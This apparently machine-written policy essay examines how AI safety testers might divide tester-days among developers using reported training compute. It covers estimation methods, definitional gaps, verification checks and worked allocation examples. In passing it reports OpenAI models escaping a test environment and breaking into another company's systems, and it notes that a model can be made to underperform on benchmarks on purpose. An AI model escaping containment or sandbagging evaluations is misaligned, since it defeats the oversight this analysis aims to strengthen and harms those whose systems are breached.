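# Allocating safety-testing effort across AI developers when compute reports are unreliable

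## Who tests AI developers, and how a testing budget could be divided

AI safety testing means examining an AI model, or the company that builds it, for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The companies do much of this themselves. Government institutes, the European Union's AI Office and a small number of non-profit and commercial evaluators do some of it from outside. None of these bodies has enough qualified people to examine everything closely, so those that test several developers have to decide how many days to spend on each.

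One possible basis for that decision is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute usually means a more capable model, and the figure can be known before testing begins. But the testing body normally gets it from the developer, who may measure it badly or understate it to reduce testing. There is hardly any direct evidence on how much inaccurate reports worsen the division of testing effort. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the mathematics of allocation, models of auditors and the people they audit, and fields with a longer history of inspection.

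### What testers do

Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Others assess the company's safety procedures, and these are the closest to a financial audit. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red-teaming, in which researchers try to get round a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. A developer who sees bad results can add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the release.

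How long a test takes depends on how much the testers want to see. The evaluation researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. A check of the finished booking may show success even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who reads every step will notice.

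Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues that some of the worst failures can happen much earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around a model as on the model itself. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, fits the argument. An embedded team takes months of people's time, while a pre-release test takes days.

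### Why testing capacity is scarce

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government tester, with an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. The British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. La Nación adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either, but the unit that uses them has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

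Evaluators also get little time with each model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to, and that it cut the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

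Outside investigators did not get much more time even after a serious incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members of METR, a prominent evaluation non-profit, and one researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end, which is at most 18 person-days. The team had so much material that it handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

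Salaries are only part of the cost of testing. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have. Larger tests also use more computing power. One company that wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test would have had to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed many of these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, a larger budget would buy less testing than its size suggests, and a budget counted in working days leaves out much of the cost.

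### How effort is directed today

The clearest legal use of compute is in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the provider can contest the classification. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on other criteria. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

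Above the compute threshold, the amount of compute has no stated effect on how closely the AI Office examines a provider. Scrutiny depends instead on whether the provider follows an approved code of practice, which is one way to show compliance with the Act. For providers that do, the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the code. Other providers may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they are doing. Of all these arrangements, this comes closest to a rule for distributing effort, and it directs more effort to the providers the regulator knows least about.

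The Office followed a similar pattern in its first formal requests for information, in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

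In the United States, most testing arrangements are voluntary. NPR reported around the start of October 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluation. Illinois is a partial exception, because its Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits of large developers. This in effect allots one audit a year to each developer above a size threshold, regardless of how those developers differ.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they pledged, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The administration has not explained how it will monitor them. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most advanced ones), but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

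OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, on quite different terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as intellectual property. Mother Jones pointed out that Transluce gets only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so they are directed by compute use, though within one company.

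Nobody planned this division of testing effort. Evaluators go where developers invite them, and the invitations became more generous after a public scandal. Governments also depend on developers' goodwill. The UK institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In a September 2026 letter, it relayed Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the United States could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model. A month later, the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

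### Compute as a filter and compute as a measure

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute as a regulatory tool in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas capability tests have to wait for a model. The estimate takes only simple arithmetic. One Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the EU's threshold corresponds to roughly 53,000 such chips running at that speed for a week. Compute also tracks capability. Researchers have repeatedly found that prediction error falls as training compute rises (a pattern known as scaling laws), and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Developers usually gain little by using less compute to evade the threshold, since doing so tends to produce a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can in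 principle check the figure. And because compute costs money, a compute threshold spares small firms and covers those that can afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

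Dividing testing effort among developers by compute requires more accurate figures than using compute as a filter, which only separates developers above a threshold from those below it. For a developer far above the threshold, a report that is wrong by a factor of two changes nothing. A division of effort depends on the ratios between developers, so the same error moves testers from one company to another. Heim and Koessler remark that the exact method of measurement is not critical, given that the compute of large training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a filter, but in a budget, a twofold difference in method between two developers would distort their shares for as long as it lasted.

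Compute still has some merit as a measure. If more compute means more ability and wider use, then more is at stake at the larger developer, and no other number is available so early for every developer. But this extends the argument for using compute as a filter, and nobody seems to have made it in detail. Searches found no law or study that divides testing effort among AI developers by reported compute. The unpublished American framework could contain such a rule, though nothing public suggests that it does.

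### Selecting companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large companies, possibly selected by their annual spending on AI research or on compute. They object to training-compute thresholds for single models partly because, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. They also object that a powerful system now often combines several models with other software and gets part of its ability from the compute used to run it, which a training figure omits. Some of the risks that concern them, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, are not properties of a model.

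This is the more natural way for a body that allots testing days to companies to choose whom to examine, and Apollo's point about procedures and internal use supports it. It helps less with dividing the budget. A spending trigger is also a threshold, and the spending figure would normally come from the developer, as compute reports do. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. With so few, almost any sensible threshold will include all of them, and deciding how much testing each should get is harder.

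### Notation and a worked example

Let C be a developer's true training compute and R the compute it reports. A testing body might count either the developer's largest model or everything it trained in a year, as long as R and C follow the same definition. The reporting error is the ratio R/C, which is 1 for an accurate report and 0.5 for a developer that reports half its true compute, whether by mistake or on purpose. Verification means checking R against other evidence and is separate from testing the model.

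The budget B counts tester-days, each of them one day of work by one qualified evaluator, and x is the number of tester-days that a developer gets. An allocation rule turns the reports into values of x. The power rule covers many of the obvious choices with a single formula. For developer i among n developers,

x_i = B × R_i^a / (R_1^a + R_2^a + … + R_n^a)

The testing body chooses the exponent a. With a = 0, every developer gets the same share. With a = 1, shares are proportional to reported compute. The square-root rule, a = 1/2, lies in between. A threshold rule instead tests only the developers above a compute line. If audits come only in whole units, each developer gets a whole number of them, called its quota.

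The second exponent, b, is a fact about the world that the testing body has to guess. The harm weight, C^b, expresses how much an undetected problem matters. If b = 0, a missed problem is equally bad at any developer. If b = 1, it is ten times as bad at a developer with ten times the compute. Heim and Koessler describe high uncertainty about the risk associated with different amounts of compute. The rule uses R, but the harm depends on C, so a false report can misdirect testing. Excess loss is how much worse an allocation performs, in per cent, than the best possible division of the same budget.

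As an illustration, take five invented developers, A to E, with true compute of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units, and a testing body with 1,000 tester-days. If all five report accurately, the power rule gives these shares, rounded to whole days:

| Developer | True compute C | Equal shares (a = 0) | Square-root rule (a = 1/2) | Proportional rule (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 340 | 500 |
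| B | 20 | 200 | 215 | 200 |
| C | 15 | 200 | 186 | 150 |
| D | 10 | 200 | 152 | 100 |
| E | 5 | 200 | 107 | 50 |

Four or five full-time evaluators work about a thousand tester-days in a year. If they always work as a team of five, the 20 business days in AEF-1 take 100 tester-days. Under the proportional rule, developer D just gets that amount, A gets five times that amount, and E gets half of it. Equal shares give every developer twice the AEF-1 figure, but A then gets no more testing than a developer a tenth of its size.

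## How accurate reports of training compute are

The worked example assumed that all five developers report accurately, but nobody knows how accurately real developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from models whose developers published enough detail for outsiders to redo the calculation.

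A compute figure can mislead a testing body in four ways. The developer may measure its compute badly, count different things from its competitors, or report only one of several models it trained. Even a complete, correct figure may be a poor guide to risk. Better measurement fixes only the first problem, which is probably the smallest.

### Counting chips and hours

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), the share of peak speed the chips reach.

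C = N × L × H × U

In its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of a language model it calls Model H from the developer's chip use. The developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, training took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23).

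The chip-hours come from the model's published description and the speed from the chip's specifications, so most of the uncertainty is in the 50% utilisation figure. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%. Model H would have taken 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%, a threefold range. A developer that logs its runs can measure utilisation and avoid most of this uncertainty.

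A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed, so assuming the wrong number format can double or halve the compute estimate. Some runs mix formats. Hardware failures have little effect on the estimate. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

The method misses computation on chips that the developer doesn't control, for example when the developer pays to query another company's model. It also lumps together everything that ran on the developer's own chips, so it can't separate the activities that a regulator wants to count from the rest.

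### Counting parameters and tokens

The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. In a "dense" language model, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens,

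C ≈ 6 × P × D

The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A developer knows both inputs to the simple formula almost exactly, and the formula is a good approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. The simple estimate is about 6% lower.

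Large errors come from putting the wrong number into the formula. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. For a hypothetical model that has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion at a time, using the larger number would overstate compute tenfold. D is also easy to get wrong, because it must include repetitions. The developer of the Commission's Model G went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so using the dataset's size as D would give a figure 164 times too low.

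### How close a developer can get

Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods on 23 models for which both estimates exist. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier study they cite found differences of at most a factor of two, though a standard deviation that large suggests that some of the 23 pairs were further apart. These are favourable cases, because the developers had disclosed the necessary details, which most don't, and as far as anyone knows they had no testing to avoid by misreporting compute.

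They recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator take the geometric mean. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but it doesn't correct errors the estimates share, such as a training phase the developer left out of both.

The European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, are less demanding. A provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. The provider must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

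The 30% margin is a percentage of reported compute (R), so true compute (C) can be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. The reporting error R/C can therefore range from 0.77 to 1.43, meaning a developer can understate its compute by up to 23% or overstate it by up to 43%. Two developers with the same true compute could file reports that differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and both be within the margin.

Training compute is harder to estimate before training begins. Erben and colleagues think a developer can usually be sure that a model will exceed the EU threshold only one to three weeks before the start of final pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text). Three to twelve months ahead, the developer has an approximate parameter count and a limit on available chips. A testing body that plans its budget a year in advance would rely mostly on forecasts, whose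 errors could be well above 30%.

### Why outsiders' estimates are so much wider

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute for many models whose developers haven't disclosed it. Its *Estimation* page gives three grades of confidence, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" values should be right within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31, which is roughly a thousandfold range.

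An outsider estimates training compute with the same arithmetic as the developer, but has to guess numbers that the developer can look up, and the errors multiply. For example, if the estimates of the number of chips and the training time are each off by a factor of 2, and the estimate of utilisation by a factor of 1.5, all in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 6.

The reliability of a compute estimate depends on which information is missing. When only the utilisation is unknown, Epoch AI still grades the estimate as confident, because utilisation is typically 30% to 50% for language models. MedBERT's developers reported training for one week on one chip, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch AI lowers its grade to "likely". It grades the estimate for OpenAI's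 GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

The grades somewhat understate how certain the compute figures are, since each grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size). However, they can overstate the certainty of figures that developers report directly, because these count as confident on the developer's word alone.

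Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because outsiders rarely know the hardware's utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, because it is simple and lets developers keep their designs secret. Both preferences make sense given the information each party has. For a testing body, an honest developer's report is far better than any estimate it could make from public information. If it stops trusting a report, its own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, so it could detect a gross understatement but not a modest one.

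### What counts as training compute

Two developers can measure their compute perfectly and still report figures that aren't comparable, because "training" has no natural boundary. The European Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model) if the data is not public. It excludes, among other things, the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's answers while it learns, and experiments that contributed only to the researchers' knowledge.

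In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded branches, but not openly available resources or work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues count only computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs tied to that model's current state.

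| Activity | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model's parameters | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless only to reduce societal risk |
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Left out if reusable for other models | Counts |
| Training a distillation parent | Left out | Left out if the parent no longer changes | Counts, unless others released it openly |
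| Training a reward model | Left out | Left out if the reward model no longer changes | Counts |
| Failed experiments, discarded branches | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | Left out | Counts, unless only to reduce societal risk |

These choices can change the total far more than measurement error does. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generation uses 200 units of compute for every 60 used in training. A developer that left out generation would report less than a quarter of the compute used in that phase.

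The most extreme case in Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count the search as training compute, because the moves were useful mainly for training that particular version of the program. Leaving it out would make the count too low by a factor of more than 500. They see similar self-play techniques emerging in language models.

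The compute reported for a combined model also depends on the counting rule. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into a mixture of experts. The Commission's rule adds up the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, but admit that a developer could use this to hide compute.

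Casper and colleagues are most worried about distillation. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the direct development cost of its V3 model at under $6 million, leaving out the cost of the more powerful parent model from which V3 had partly learned. They call this a loophole, and the EU guidelines now contain a version of it. A provider must count the compute used to generate non-public data with a parent model, but not the compute used to train the parent. A developer that wants a low figure therefore has a reason to shift work into the parent's training.

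Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that lists each activity and justifies each estimate and exemption. For a body dividing a testing budget, this seems more useful than a long argument about the right definition. If every developer itemises, the body can add up the same items for each of them and redo the sum when the definition changes. The guidelines do ask for documentation, but the body could not make these comparisons from a single total with a 30% margin.

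### One model or a whole company

A developer can follow the definition exactly and still leave out most of its computing, because the EU's rules apply to individual models, while safety-testing effort is allocated by company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share presumably includes experiments, safety research and internal use as well as the training of released models, so the training run for any one model may be a modest part of it.

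Ranking developers by annual total can give a different order from ranking them by largest model, even when every report is accurate. Suppose the 15 and 10 units of developers C and D in the worked example are annual totals, and that C trained three models of equal size while D trained one. C has the larger annual total, but its largest model used 5 units and D's used 10.

Some large internal models and fairly extensive modifications may never appear in a report because of gaps in the law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

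In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they divide compute among uses. They suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and that outside researchers estimate them from public sources. They want to measure the automation of AI research, but the same figures would help a testing body see how much of a company's compute its reports cover. Industry totals would not help, because the testing body needs separate figures for each company.

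### From compute to risk

Even with exact compute figures for every developer, a testing body would still have to decide how much more testing a developer with ten times the compute deserves. The harm weight C^b addresses this question. Researchers disagree even about simple compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour them if regulators design them well, others would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group would use them only alongside other measures.

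Post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, is one reason to doubt the accuracy of compute reports. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one part of post-training, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. But post-training took roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. Steps that use very little compute can matter too. Training the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The average gain was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that bear on systemic risk.

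Two developers with the same compute can also have models of quite different ability if one has better algorithms. A testing body could in principle correct for this, but Erben and colleagues say that measuring algorithmic efficiency at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

A training figure also omits inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. It concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but do not govern what happens afterwards. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, and suggests measuring capability by a weighted sum of their logarithms. That would be a better measure,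 but a testing body would have to choose the weights and obtain a second figure from each developer, which would have its own errors.

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To critics who say that small models often outperform larger ones, they reply that the threshold only has to capture the largest models because the Commission can designate smaller ones separately. This is a good defence of compute as a filter, but it applies to a formula that divides tester-days only if the testing body can also depart from the formula.

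### What the available checks can catch

A dishonest developer can report less compute than a training run used, or not report the run at all. Most checks work better against one of these than the other.

The easiest check is to ask for both estimates and compare them. This catches arithmetic errors, forgotten training phases and careless lies. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But the developer supplies all the inputs, and if it halves both its chip-hours and its token count, the two estimates will still agree. The regulator can add a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which a dishonest developer would also have to falsify consistently. Raw logs would be harder to fake, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips something fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben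 and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip.

Cloud companies keep their own records, for billing and monitoring, of how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A regulator can use these records to calculate an upper bound on the customer's training compute. This would expose a report that exceeded the bound, but not necessarily one that was too low. To detect an understatement, the regulator also needs more detailed workload data showing what the chips were doing. Cloud records are less useful when a developer splits its work among several cloud companies, owns its data centres, or is part of the same company as its cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers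 ask their cloud companies for records to back up their reports.

Benchmark scores provide a rough check on reported compute without requiring anyone's cooperation. A model that scores far higher than its reported compute would predict deserves a closer look, but the scores alone can't show whether the developer understated its compute or found a better training method. Epoch AI uses scores to estimate compute when little else is available, and notes that scores become less predictable when models differ in design or data. A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose.

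These comparisons are of little help in finding undeclared training runs, although benchmark scores may reveal one if the developer has released the resulting model. The other way to find such runs is to look for the computing resources they require. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company disclosures, chip sales, energy use and satellite images.

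In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, until the government revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from this that such reporting is administratively feasible, but adds that nobody has tested its accuracy against companies that want to evade it. Knowing that a company owns a reportable cluster also gives almost no information about how many training runs it carried out in a year at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a cluster just large enough to be reportable could complete one in under three days at 40% utilisation.

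The smaller the training runs monitors want to find, the smaller the clusters they have to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and would prohibit training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would license or monitor clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100 chips. Sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers, so they are easier to hide than a large data centre.

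Whistleblowers can expose both kinds of misreporting, and they may be the only source that can tell a testing body whether an error was deliberate. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to breaches of its rules. This check works only if someone who knows both what the company did and what it reported is willing to speak. Chips that log their own activity would depend less on someone coming forward. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal that combines such chips with regular inspections of the logs and tracking of chip sales, which could catch both understated and undeclared runs. The technology does not exist yet, and a complete system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to take part.

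## How a reporting error changes each developer's share

The European Commission's guidelines allow an honest report to be off by up to 30%, and a dishonest one can be off by any amount. The allocation rule determines how much testing effort these errors move. Under a power rule with an exponent between 0 and 1, every error moves some effort, but by a smaller percentage than the error. With thresholds and whole audits, small errors often change nothing, but occasionally one moves a large block of effort.

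### Power rules

Write s_i for developer i's share of the budget, so that s_i = x_i / B. Taking logarithms of the power rule gives

ln x_i = ln B + a ln R_i − ln(R_1^a + R_2^a + … + R_n^a)

When R_i rises by 1%, the term a ln R_i adds a% to the testing effort developer i receives. The sum in the last term also grows by a × s_i %, because developer i contributes a fraction s_i of it. Developer i's effort therefore rises by a(1 − s_i)%. Only the sum changes for the other developers, so each one's effort falls by a × s_i %.

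The larger a developer's share of the budget, the less an error in its report changes its own testing effort in percentage terms, and the more it changes the other developers'. In the worked example, developer A has half the budget under the proportional rule. If it reports 1% less compute, it loses 0.5% of its effort, or 2.5 tester-days, and the other four developers gain 0.5% each. Under the square-root rule, A loses only 0.33%, about one day. Developer E has 5% of the budget under the proportional rule, so the same error reduces its effort by 0.95%, about half a day, and the others gain only 0.05% each.

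These percentages hold for small errors. For larger ones, it is easier to recalculate the shares. Suppose A reports either 30% less than its actual compute or only a third of it, and the other four developers report accurately. The table gives tester-days, rounded to whole days.

| Developer | Proportional: accurate | A 30% too low | A at a third | Square-root: accurate | A 30% too low | A at a third |
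|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 412 | 250 | 340 | 301 | 229 |
| B | 200 | 235 | 300 | 215 | 227 | 251 |
| C | 150 | 176 | 225 | 186 | 197 | 217 |
| D | 100 | 118 | 150 | 152 | 161 | 177 |
| E | 50 | 59 | 75 | 107 | 114 | 125 |

If A underreports its compute by 30%, it receives 18% less testing under the proportional rule and 11% less under the square-root rule. If it reports only a third of its compute, the reductions are 50% and 33%, and under both rules A receives less testing than B, even though B is less than half A's size.

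The ratio between two developers' testing effort is (R_i / R_j)^a, so a smaller exponent reduces the effect of a reporting error. An error that triples the ratio of their reports triples the ratio of their effort under the proportional rule (a = 1) and multiplies it by about 1.7 under the square-root rule (a = 1/2). With a = 0, the error has no effect because the rule ignores reports. Whether ignoring them is worthwhile depends on how many problems testing misses when developers get the wrong shares.

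### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose now that all the developers misreport at once, and let e_i be developer i's reporting error, R_i / C_i. If s_i is the share it would get from accurate reports, then

effort from the actual reports / effort from accurate reports = e_i^a / (s_1 e_1^a + s_2 e_2^a + … + s_n e_n^a)

The denominator is a weighted average of every developer's error, each raised to the power a. If all five developers report 70% of their actual compute, the numerator and denominator are equal and nobody's effort changes. Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, call a method "homogeneous" if multiplying every claim by the same factor leaves the result unchanged, and count this among the minimum requirements for any reasonable method of proportional division.

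A definition of training compute that covers only half of what it should doesn't change the division if it covers half at every developer. In practice, the fraction covered will probably vary. Leaving out synthetic data, for example, lowers the figure most for the developers that generate the most of it. Leaving out the same amount of compute at every developer also changes the division. If all five developers in the example left out two units, A's allocation would rise from 500 tester-days to 533 under the proportional rule, and E's would fall from 50 to 33.

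Even if every developer stays within the Commission's 30% margin, reporting errors can change a single developer's allocation by 150 tester-days under the proportional rule. Developer A gets 350 tester-days if it reports as little as the margin allows (77% of its true compute) and the others report as much as the margin allows (143%). If the errors are reversed, A gets 650. Under the square-root rule, A's allocation ranges from 274 to 412.

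### Thresholds

Under a threshold rule, by contrast, underreporting can remove a developer from testing entirely. For example, if the testing body divides its 1,000 tester-days equally among developers that report more than 12 units, A, B and C get 333 days each when their reports are accurate. If C reports 30% too little, its figure drops from 15 to 10.5, so it gets no testing and A and B get 500 days each.

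A smaller understatement is enough for C. Anything over 20% takes it below the line, and the Commission's margin permits 23%. A could leave out three-quarters of its compute without losing any testing days. An overstatement can also shift testing effort. If D reports more than 12 units instead of its true 10, it joins the group, and A, B and C each drop to 250 days.

Given the margin, a developer that reports R has true compute between 0.7R and 1.3R. It is certainly above a line T only if 0.7R is greater than T, which means a report of more than 1.43T. It is certainly below only if 1.3R is less than T, which means a report under 0.77T. Any report in between does not show which side of the line the developer is on. For a line at 12 units, this ambiguous band runs from 9.2 to 17.1, so accurate reports from both C and D fall inside it. If the body had to rely on outside estimates that might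 be wrong by a factor of three, the band would run from 4 to 36, and only A would be outside it.

Errors shared by all developers don't cancel out here either. If all five underreport their compute by 30%, the threshold stays at 12 units, so C's reported compute falls below it and C drops out of the allocation.

Moving the threshold does not remove the band. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold will include models of little concern and a high one will miss some that matter.

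### How many models crowd the line

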